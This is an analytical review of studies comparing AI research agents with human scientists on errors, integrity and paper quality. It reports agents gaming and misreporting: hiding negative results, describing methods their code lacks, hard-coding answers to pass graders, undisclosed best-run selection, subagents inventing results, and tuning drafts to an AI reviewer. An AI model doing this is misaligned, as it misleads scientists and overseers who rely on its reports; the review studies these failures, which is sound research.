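In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues regard this as the most common failure, but they are less certain about the group of failures it belongs to than about the others, because failures in that group require more judgement. The agent overstated its results and hid negative ones in 78% of the runs, drew a conclusion that its method couldn't support in 77.5%, and described a method that its code didn't implement in 72%.

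Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and saw similar behaviour, with the agent checking its own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. It then wrote a program to check that every run on the script's list had finished. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and Fable 5 kept relying on that result in later reviews even though four planned experiments were missing.

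In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent knew that it had missed a requirement and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol saw that its method did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset, and also did worse on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper around these results and acknowledged them. The paper falls short of what the scientist wanted, but openly reporting a failed method is good practice and should not count as an error in the same way as a false claim.

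Someone who reads only the finished paper will miss most of these errors. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting an AI reviewer's score on its own, and it identifies three types of failure using reviews that include the agents' files.

### Choosing whatever scores best

Agents also produce misleading results by trying many things and keeping the best score. The research group Epoch AI observed this in InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best agents achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

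According to the summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result on each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their own records show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed the selection that its rules didn't allow.

Choosing separately for each dataset is worse than choosing one lucky run. In the bird example, the best of ten equally good runs scored about 0.77 points too high on average. If an agent tests ten such models on four datasets and reports the one with the best average, some of the luck cancels out and the excess falls to about 0.39 points. If it reports the best score on each dataset, the average keeps the full 0.77 points, and no single model will have achieved it. (This assumes that luck on one dataset is independent of luck on the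 others.)

Selecting for a high score can also select for leakage. *LeakBench* (2026) examines programs that build prediction models for hospital patients, and checks whether the models use information that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. One program repeatedly added a variable to maximise the score on validation data and ended up choosing leaking variables, as did an automated model-building tool. The programs with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed this check. In one comparison, the score was 0.28 with the leak and 0.14 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

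These programs are much simpler than a research agent, but an agent can do the same thing deliberately. One task from Fei and colleagues was to train a model to solve equations from examples. The instructions happened to mention the exact solution to one equation, so the agent typed in that formula and never opened the training data. Its answer was almost perfectly accurate but involved no machine learning. In another task, the agent's program returned a stored answer by default and ran the required search only if someone changed a setting that the graders never changed. The agent described this in its code, so anyone who read the code could have spotted it.

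*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) suggests that such shortcuts are more common than real inventions. It classifies 252 solutions that agents produced for AI research tasks. Most combine known techniques, and the rest more often exploit a loophole in the scoring than use a new method that held up. The researchers sorted the solutions with an AI model and checked by hand only those labelled new, which could make loopholes look more common, relative to new methods, than they were.

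### Older systems and newer models

Agents from 2025 appear to have invented results much more often. In MLR-Bench (Lee et al., 2025), agents chose and carried out their own machine learning projects, and about 80% of the coding-agent tasks produced fabricated or invalid results. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a test of two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The systems looked at test data during training, chose easy benchmarks over representative ones, misused metrics and reported results selectively.

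The 80% is not directly comparable with the newer figures because it combines invented results with invalid ones. Still, the stronger models now rarely invent results. Fei and colleagues found invented results in three of 100 runs each with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 with Qwen3.7-Max. How often a model invented sources was less closely related to its strength. The openly available GLM-5.2 did so in the fewest runs, 13, and the small GPT-5-mini in the most, 61.

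Fei and colleagues found unsupported claims about equally often in all eight of their set-ups, and predicted that stronger models were unlikely to get rid of them. Results for GPT-6 Astra, which they did not test, are evidence against this. *Into the Unknown* put none of Astra's 15 papers in its groups for mismatches between text and code or for numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-5.6 Sol had five papers in the first group and three in the second, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 15 and 12. Improvement has not been steady, since Claude Opus 5 passed fewer integrity questions than Opus 4.8, before Opus 5.5 reached 90%. The agents also knew the integrity requirements in advance, and models that follow such instructions may be less careful without them.

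Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that researchers should not treat one model's failure as a limit on AI in general, because later models may not share it. The rapid change between models in *Into the Unknown* supports this. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a broad topic, without suggesting any ideas, and let them work for weeks on optimisation theory and physical science. They have checked part of the output and found no major scientific error, and a computer has verified some of the proofs.

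This result is compatible with the 114 failures because the two studies counted different things. Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for major scientific errors, whereas a paper in *Into the Unknown* could fail for one wrong number of seeds. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents also mostly did theory, where a proof can be correct regardless of what is in the logs. The two reviewed the output of their own experiment, and they estimate that a full review would take months.

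### No people under the same rubric

Fei and colleagues blame the failures on agents' inability to check their own work and act on what they find. They say a human author, by contrast, compares the number in the abstract with the one in the table and has to fix a broken baseline method before publishing, but they didn't measure how often people do either. Bianchi and colleagues found published papers whose text and tables disagree, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found neural networks published at leading conferences without a proper comparison.

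The most common integrity failure in *Into the Unknown* was a mismatch between text and code, which the audit by Iversen and colleagues showed is also common in human papers. If a scientist's papers passed 95% of the judge's integrity questions, at 17.6 questions per paper, about 59% of the papers would fail at least one. Nobody knows whether 95% is realistic. Scientists would have to do very badly to match the six agents that passed between 54% and 67% of the questions, but they might not do much better than GPT-6 Astra.

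Each of the 15 problems comes with a paper by human scientists and its code and data, so Lee and colleagues could get a first estimate of human error rates by having a judge check those papers for the same faults. They would have to adapt the questions, which they wrote for the follow-ups, and decide what to do when a human team had not kept its logs. Marking every missing log as a failure would make the scientists look worse than they are, but skipping those questions would exempt them from the checks that caught most of the agents.

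## People and agents given the same research task

The obvious way to get a human baseline is to give people and agents the same task and grade their work the same way. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for short engineering tasks. For open-ended research, they have more often compared agents' work with a standard that nobody has tested people against.

### Timed engineering tasks

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench in 2024. The benchmark has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it computes. A program scores each solution on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong solution prepared in advance.

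With a two-hour limit, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Because the ranking depended on the time allowed, a human baseline means little without its time limit.

About 18% of the experts' eight-hour attempts scored zero, a kind of failure that seldom appears in published papers.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can rebuild a machine learning paper's experiments without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which are long lists of weighted yes-or-no requirements, and an attempt's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. On a subset of three papers, the best agent scored about 27%, while machine learning PhDs scored about 41% after 48 hours of work.

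The agent's 27% is about two thirds of the 41% that the PhDs scored. The agent missed nearly three quarters of the rubric, but people with years of training also missed 59% of it. The human score is the best of three attempts, so a typical human attempt would have scored lower, just as a typical seed scores lower than the best one.

A requirement counts as missed whether it was done wrong or never attempted, so neither score is an error rate. Suppose a PhD attempts half of the rubric and gets 82% of that half right, for a score of 41%. An agent could score 27% by attempting 90% of the rubric and getting 30% of that right, or by attempting 30% and getting 90% of that right. Its error rate on the work it attempted would be 70% in the first case and 10% in the second, compared with 18% for the PhD. The scores are therefore consistent with an agent that is much less accurate than people, or one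 that is more accurate but finishes less.

The agents in both tests ran on models from 2024, and newer models do much better on this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues list several 2026 projects in which agents beat expert human performance on tasks that a program can score, including training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They also report that agents now reproduce published research far better than two years ago. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to current agents. The 41% is still a useful measurement of people, though it comes from only three papers.

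### Research questions from unpublished papers

A program can't score answers to open-ended questions, so Kirgis and colleagues devised a method called shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers would. The agent can't look up the answer or have seen it in training, and the graders have spent months on the question.

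They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure, and can adjust by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, graphics processors for experiments, internet access and several AI reviewing tools. The reviewers scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the alarm paper 1 ("Strong Reject").

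Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected most to the agent's reasoning that no warning signal taken from inside the model would work because the few it had tried didn't. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought that its results came from choices made after the fact. Both were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

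Most of what went wrong came after those first ideas, and Kirgis and colleagues sort it into five failure modes:

- **Poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs.** The agents rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
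- **Little backtracking.** Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within about ten hours and never started again from scratch, although they had days left.
- **Poor awareness of time and money.** The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Drifting from instructions.** Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

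Few of these are errors in the sense of a false or unsupported claim, although the conclusion Nguyen objected to is one. The two rejections are therefore good evidence that these agents did weak research, but little evidence of how often they reported something untrue.

### Less cherry-picking than expected

Kirgis and colleagues looked for dishonest reporting separately, by reading the agents' raw logs and all of their code. They found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. This was surprising because they had surveyed 12 collaborators before the runs, and seven of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to cherry-pick results or to try analyses until one looked significant. Four of the 11 expected an agent to misreport an experiment.

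The agents tended to do the reverse, starting with marketable claims and dropping them when the tests didn't support them. One agent ran a rival method with an equal training budget, and the comparison overturned the agent's main claim. The other got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked the statistics and found a mistake. The main agents also delegated work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. Each time, the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, noticed before the final draft.

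This is hard to reconcile with *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 papers by the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check, and 12 contained numbers that contradicted the agent's records. If that 80% rate is typical, two papers would both be free of such contradictions only 4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

A difference in definitions is more likely. Kirgis and colleagues say that their definition of reward hacking would cover only a paper that deceived its reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. A paper that reports ten seeds when the agent ran nine would not meet that definition, but it would fail the integrity check. Some of their collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking. The tasks differed too, and an agent that has already given up on a positive result has less to embellish.

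Most survey respondents were also wrong about engineering. The agents solved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers patched. Nine of the 11 respondents had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

### What the rejections can't show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own solutions to the same questions, and are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this and have released the reviews and the logs of the run whose source paper is now public. Blind ratings would remove some of these biases.

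The judges could instead be people who did not write the original study, as in a natural sciences project by Ahmed and colleagues that Kirgis and colleagues mention. But that project used studies that were already published, so the agents could have known the findings. If the findings are kept secret, the only possible judges are the few people who know them, and most of those people will have written the study.

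The study also has no real human baseline, because the original papers received no scores, only simple counts. For example, the human personality paper had 52 references and 15 figures in its main text, while the agent's had 16 references and no figures. More importantly, both questions came from papers that people had finished and thought good enough to submit, so the sample includes only questions that people managed to answer.

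A fairer baseline would be a second human team, new to the question and given the same six days. That team might also write a paper that deserved rejection, since the original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the agents, which left most of their money unspent and drew criticism mainly for their reasoning. That seems right about the agents, but it doesn't show how well people would do in six days.

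To check whether the failures came from one model or its software, the researchers repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw many of the same problems. The new agent managed its budget badly in a different way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. But it found real data to test the alarm on, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to datasets. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

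Stronger models have come out since. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend reporting each failure with its model and date, then repeating the experiment as new models arrive. Shadow evaluations suit this well because every conference brings new unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with more papers and newer models.

### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the results from October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

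The score is the share of rubric items that a model's work meets, and 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues consider that a failure because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

One of the mistakes is a clear research error. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Silently wrong setups like this one accounted for more than half of the complaints about human researchers' code in *ReproRepo*. Other shortfalls are matters of taste but lower the same score. For example, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch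 designer produced a simple one.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included newer versions of the October leaders and the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of model ability.

This test defines the human standard, 100%, as work that Epoch would accept. An employee usually reaches it after comments from colleagues and a second draft, while the models had one attempt. The PhDs in PaperBench met only 41% of a detailed rubric, so an employee's unrevised first draft would probably also fall short of 100%. Scoring such drafts would show how much of the models' 35-point shortfall is due to the standard rather than the models.

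Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right in one try and Epoch has partly automated that step. This keeps the test focused on what models can't do yet, but the average then leaves out work they have mastered. The effect is small so far, since adding a twelfth task at 100% to 11 tasks averaging 65% would raise the average to only 68%. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models pass, the average could stay near 65% while models take over more of the work.

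### When people disagree with each other

For the many research questions that have no answer key, the best available baseline is a large number of people's answers to the same question. In many-analysts studies, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known study in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

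If someone picks two of those 29 teams at random, the chance that they reached opposite conclusions is

2 × (20 × 9) ÷ (29 × 28) ≈ 44%

An agent that disagreed with a randomly chosen human team 44% of the time would be no more erratic than another human team. But if a grader treated one team's paper as the correct answer, every disagreement would count as the agent's error. The rate at which human teams disagree with each other is therefore a baseline for how much disagreement to expect before attributing any of it to error.

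The finance project with 164 human teams allows a more detailed comparison, because each team estimated the same six annual trends before AI tools were in use. Huang and colleagues gave AI agents the same instructions and compared 158 AI estimates of each trend with the human estimates. Agents can differ from people in their average answer or in how spread out their answers are.

Made-up numbers show why the two need separating. Suppose the human estimates of a trend average −2% a year with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the AI estimates average −1% with a standard deviation of 2. The typical distance of a single estimate from the human average, taking the square root of the mean squared distance, is 4 points for a human team. For an AI run it combines the shift and the spread:

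√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 points

A single AI run therefore lands closer to the human average than a single human team does. The gap between the two averages is still real, because at 1 point it is almost three times its standard error, which is about 0.35 points with this many estimates.

The shift matters more as people rely on more runs, because averaging reduces the spread but not a shift that all the runs share. The average of 100 human teams would typically be 0.4 points from the true human average, while the average of 100 AI runs would still be about 1 point away. If the human average is correct, a reader who relies on one analysis in this example would do better with the agent, but a field that pools many analyses would do better with people.

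Huang and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that assumption. Some human estimates fell below −100,000% a year, and no AI estimates came close. Averaging relative changes can produce such figures when a quantity starts close to zero. For instance, a value that falls from 0.01 to −10 has changed by −100,100%. By the paper's definition, the agents' failure to produce such estimates is an "AI error", but Huang and colleagues call it benevolent because it removes a bias in the human results.

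Huang and colleagues mapped each analysis onto a smaller set of standard paths, defined by the most important choices, and plotted the resulting estimates instead of the raw ones that teams submitted. This should mostly remove the effect of a coding error that changed only one team's number. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how agents' choices differ from people's, but weak evidence about which makes more mistakes.

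### Thousands of AI analysts

Agents are cheap enough for researchers to run a many-analysts study thousands of times. Bertran and colleagues ran four language models on each of three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of whether AI help speeds up programmers, and American election surveys. They fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate, so disagreements could not come from measuring different things. The agents made the other choices, such as how to clean the data and which variables to adjust for.

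Another AI model audited the full records of all 4,946 runs and rejected 34% of them for faults such as inventing results, estimating the wrong quantity or giving no measure of uncertainty. The remaining runs still reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and on the election surveys they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Much of the disagreement therefore came from choices that passed the audit, and disagreement among human teams probably arises in a similar way.

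Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, which is hard to do with human teams. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and others that it was plausible. They told some to look for analyses that supported it, and the most extreme instructions encouraged something close to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme instructions than with the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect, which matches human studies in which teams' prior beliefs had little connection to their results.

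The rejection rate depended on the instructions too:

| Model | Rejected with neutral instructions | Rejected when encouraged to search hardest for support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |
| All four | 23% | 57% |

An agent's error rate therefore depends on the prompt, much as a human's depends on the pressure to find something, and is incomplete if reported without it. These rates are for 2025 models and may not apply to current ones. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested and had the lowest rejection rate overall, so it may have been lenient towards its own work.

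### Which designs count errors

The tests differ in whether the human side received a grade, and in whether the grade separates mistakes from other shortfalls.

| Test | Result for people | Result for agents | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Ahead with 32 hours | Ahead with two hours | How much the code improved |
| PaperBench | 41% | 27% | Share of the rubric met, with unfinished work counted as missed |
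| Shadow evaluations | No score | 2 and 1 out of 6 | Quality of a paper, plus failures found in the logs |
| Epoch AI, October | 100% by definition | 65% for the best two | Share of the rubric met, including matters of taste |
| Finance estimates | 164 estimates per trend | 158 estimates per trend | Shift and spread in the answers |
| Bertran and colleagues | No audit | 34% of runs rejected | Invalid analyses, and spread among the valid ones |

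RE-Bench and PaperBench come closest to a like-for-like comparison, but their scores mix wrong work with missing work. PaperBench's rubric consists of specific requirements, so a grader could separate the two without new experiments by marking each missed requirement in the existing human and agent attempts as wrong or not attempted. The error rate would then be the share of attempted requirements that were done wrong.

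Bertran and colleagues counted invalid analyses by agents directly, but there is no matching count for human teams. Their auditor checks full transcripts, which human teams don't produce, but most of its questions concern the method and could be answered from a team's code and report. Running it on the 29 teams that analyzed the soccer data would show how many human analyses it rejects. If it rejected about a quarter, the 23% rejection rate for agents with neutral instructions would look ordinary, but there would also be reason to suspect that the auditor is too strict.

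## Human and agent papers judged by the same reviewers

Lee and colleagues had an AI judge grade 135 papers written by agents, but none written by people. Two projects from autumn 2026 gave the same AI reviewers both agent and human papers. The agents' papers did better on several measures, but these reviewers read only the papers, not the code or logs.

### A community of 936 agents

The larger project, *A Society of AI Scientists*, ran for twelve weeks from mid-August. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, led by alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers, gave 936 agents from 35 laboratories a shared preprint server and chat rooms. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that people chose the hardware, budgets and research topics, and left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.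 The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small, openly available language models, though בליזובסקי (2026), in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*, also mentions solar physics and checks of medical research.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. This is close to what Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommended for preventing misattributed numbers, and it seems to have worked. Agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested, whereas most papers in *Into the Unknown* had a number that didn't match the records. However, the auditors were also agents, and recomputing, like a rerun, can't reveal a bug that had already corrupted the saved files.

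Agents also reported failures. Only 22.6% of the studies claimed support for their main hypothesis, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. That laboratory gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, which few human researchers can expect.

### The comparison with human preprints

Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models read the full texts without author names and rated them out of ten.

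| Quality rated | Agents' average lead over people (points) |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed for reproduction | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

This design is fairer than most because the same reviewers judged both human and agent papers, and because it compares the agents' raw drafts with preprints instead of papers that conferences have already selected.

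Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. But the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lead therefore seems to come more from the procedure than from the agents, and a human laboratory could adopt the same procedure.

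The human preprints date from the second half of 2026, so many of them probably contain AI-written text too.

### What the judges could not see

The strongest evidence against the Gemini ratings comes from the same project. In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each submission. The referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, about four cents each.

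In one test, the referees read 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions that disclosed the limitation. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. A referee who objected to two-thirds of all papers at random would do about as well. The agent editing the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

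All 21 text-only judge set-ups that the project tested also failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. The Gemini judges read only text too, so their ratings deserve the same suspicion whether or not they were among the 21.

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees' credit ran out, the editor opened the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each:

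- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and withdrew it because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Like the copied bird photographs, the leak was a fault in the code, not the paper.

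Criticism based only on a paper's text can still identify what to check. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms, about half, and in 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones. The editor had to run the code to find out which criticisms overturned the conclusion.

The agents' largest lead, for claims that match the evidence, is particularly doubtful. Maier calls interpretation their weakest link, and the journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. At one point agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (refusals from a service that has received too many requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The ratings could be right if human preprints overclaim even more, or the judges may have rewarded cautious wording. In the study by Kirgis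 and colleagues, David Africa called the agent's paper "dense and heavily hedged" and said this often obscured what the agent had done.

### New methods and claimed wins

Ahmad and colleagues also compared what the papers contributed in continual learning, the agents' largest topic, which is about teaching a model new tasks without it losing the ability to do old ones. They compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers accepted by major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built and stopped there.

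Part of this gap comes from selection, since conferences prefer new methods that outperform existing ones and nobody had filtered the agents' studies. But selection probably can't explain all of it. ICLR accepted about 32% of submissions in 2025. If the other conferences had similar acceptance rates, and none of the rejected papers had introduced anything new, 29% of all submissions would still have done so (0.32 × 90%). Even with this very pessimistic assumption about rejected papers, the human share is higher than the agents' 20%.

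The gap in the Gemini judges' novelty scores was only 0.39 points out of ten. The samples differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but AI judges seem to be poor at rating novelty. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and automated judges' ratings agreed only weakly with theirs. The scientists came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and they rated ideas, not finished papers.

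Less ambitious studies can have lower error rates. A study that doesn't claim to beat a baseline method avoids a common source of error, since many such claims in human papers fail when someone tunes the baseline properly. The 76% figure counts claimed improvements, which nobody has retested.

### Null results, counted on both sides

Researchers have counted one mistake in both agents' and people's papers, which is treating a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect. Such a result means only that the test couldn't rule out chance. Suppose a new bird classifier really is half a point better than the old one, and the standard error of the measured gap is also half a point. A test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the improvement only about 17% of the time. A researcher who wrote "the new classifier is no better" after the other 83% of tests would be wrong every time.

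Maier reports that 68% of 552 agent abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. People often do this too. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, read 283 articles on animal behaviour and related topics. *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* (Aczel, Palfi and colleagues, 2018) covered three psychology journals, and a conference abstract by Szollosi, Szaszi and colleagues, from the same group, applied a narrower definition to nearly the same set of articles. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (2025) covered ten psychology journals.

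| Papers | What the researchers counted | Share with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, mostly on AI | 552 abstracts with null results | 68% |
| People, animal behaviour (Farrar and colleagues) | 278 statements of results in abstracts | 63% |
| People, animal behaviour (Farrar and colleagues) | 63 broader conclusions in abstracts | 29% |
| People, psychology (Aczel and colleagues) | 137 findings in abstracts | 72% |
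| People, psychology (Szollosi and colleagues) | 134 abstracts, counting only conclusions that go beyond the people tested | 23% |
| People, psychology (*Nonsignificance misinterpreted*) | Articles with any such misreading | 81% |
| People, psychology (*Nonsignificance misinterpreted*) | Articles with a misreading that goes beyond the people tested | 58% |

The human figures run from 23% to 81%, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Farrar and colleagues counted even "there was no evidence of an effect" as a claim of no effect, and they point out that loose wording needn't mean the author misunderstood the test. If the agents' 68% includes loose wording, it is ordinary by human standards. If it covers only firm conclusions that no effect exists, the agents are worse than people, by 10 points on one comparison and around 40 on the other two. The fields also differ, and none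 of the human figures comes from machine learning.

The rate per paper looks very different. About 59% of the agents' studies had a null result in the abstract, so about 40% of all their studies contained the mistake (0.59 × 68%). In McGreivy and Hakim's sample, only 12 of 232 human abstracts mentioned any negative result. Even if all 12 contained the mistake, the human rate per paper would be about 5%. People would then appear to make the mistake an eighth as often, but only because they seldom report null results.

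### AI reviewers and Google's ScientistTwo

The second project compared agents' papers with papers that had passed peer review. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that starts from an accepted human paper and its code, then looks for a method that beats it. The system tests ideas on a small part of the benchmark, runs the promising ones in full, improves them over several rounds, and writes a paper about the best one. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, and each paper took two to three days and cost about $3,800 on average.

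Two AI reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, gave scores out of ten to the agent's papers and to the human papers it had started from. The ICML papers were spotlights, which the conference had singled out as especially good.

| Source of the problems | ScholarPeer: human papers | ScholarPeer: ScientistTwo | Stanford: human papers | Stanford: ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
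| ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

ScholarPeer's scores are nearly useless for this comparison because ScientistTwo revised its drafts to satisfy ScholarPeer. On the ICML problems, two rounds of revision raised ScholarPeer's score from 5.2 to 7.6, while the Stanford reviewer's score rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. The revisions did more than fit the papers to ScholarPeer's preferences, since the share of papers that the Stanford reviewer would accept rose from 49% to 69%. But most of the gain in points didn't carry over to the Stanford reviewer, which had played no part in the writing.

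The Stanford reviewer's scores give ScientistTwo a lead of 0.2 points on ICLR papers and 0.1 on NeurIPS papers, but both leads could easily be due to chance. The ICLR comparison has only four or five papers on each side, and the NeurIPS lead is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17. ScientistTwo's 0.4-point deficit against the spotlight papers is nearly four times its standard error. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet reach spotlight quality.

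The Stanford reviewer is also poor at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* ran it on 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Accepted papers scored only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores, though some of that difference is built in because the conference used the human scores to decide. The Stanford reviewer would have accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, so it was right about 62% of the time when both groups count equally, where chance is 50%. Other AI reviewers may do somewhat better. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, 2026) reports 66% on the same kind of measure for papers too recent to be in its reviewer's training data, about as good as human reviewers. AI reviewers can also disagree with each other. *Can AI Evaluate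 AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) had three language models score the same 75 AI-written papers, and one of them agreed only weakly with the others, with a correlation of about 0.32.

Predicting a conference's decision is a different task from finding errors. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also used the Stanford reviewer on 117 papers by three agents from early 2026. Claude Code averaged 5.45 and Codex 4.93, even though 31% of Claude Code's papers had results that didn't match the files, against 5% of Codex's. Different AI reviewers that could open the code and logs gave scores that were 0.85 points lower for Claude Code and 0.42 lower for Codex, though some of the drop may only mean that these reviewers were stricter.

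ScientistTwo's integrity audit is better evidence about errors than its review scores. Before any repairs, 11 of 50 papers described a method that didn't match their code, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. Nam and colleagues added agents that find and correct these faults, and the final 49 papers had none. The auditors also reproduced every reported score by rerunning the code. They didn't audit the human papers in the same way, although those papers also came with code.

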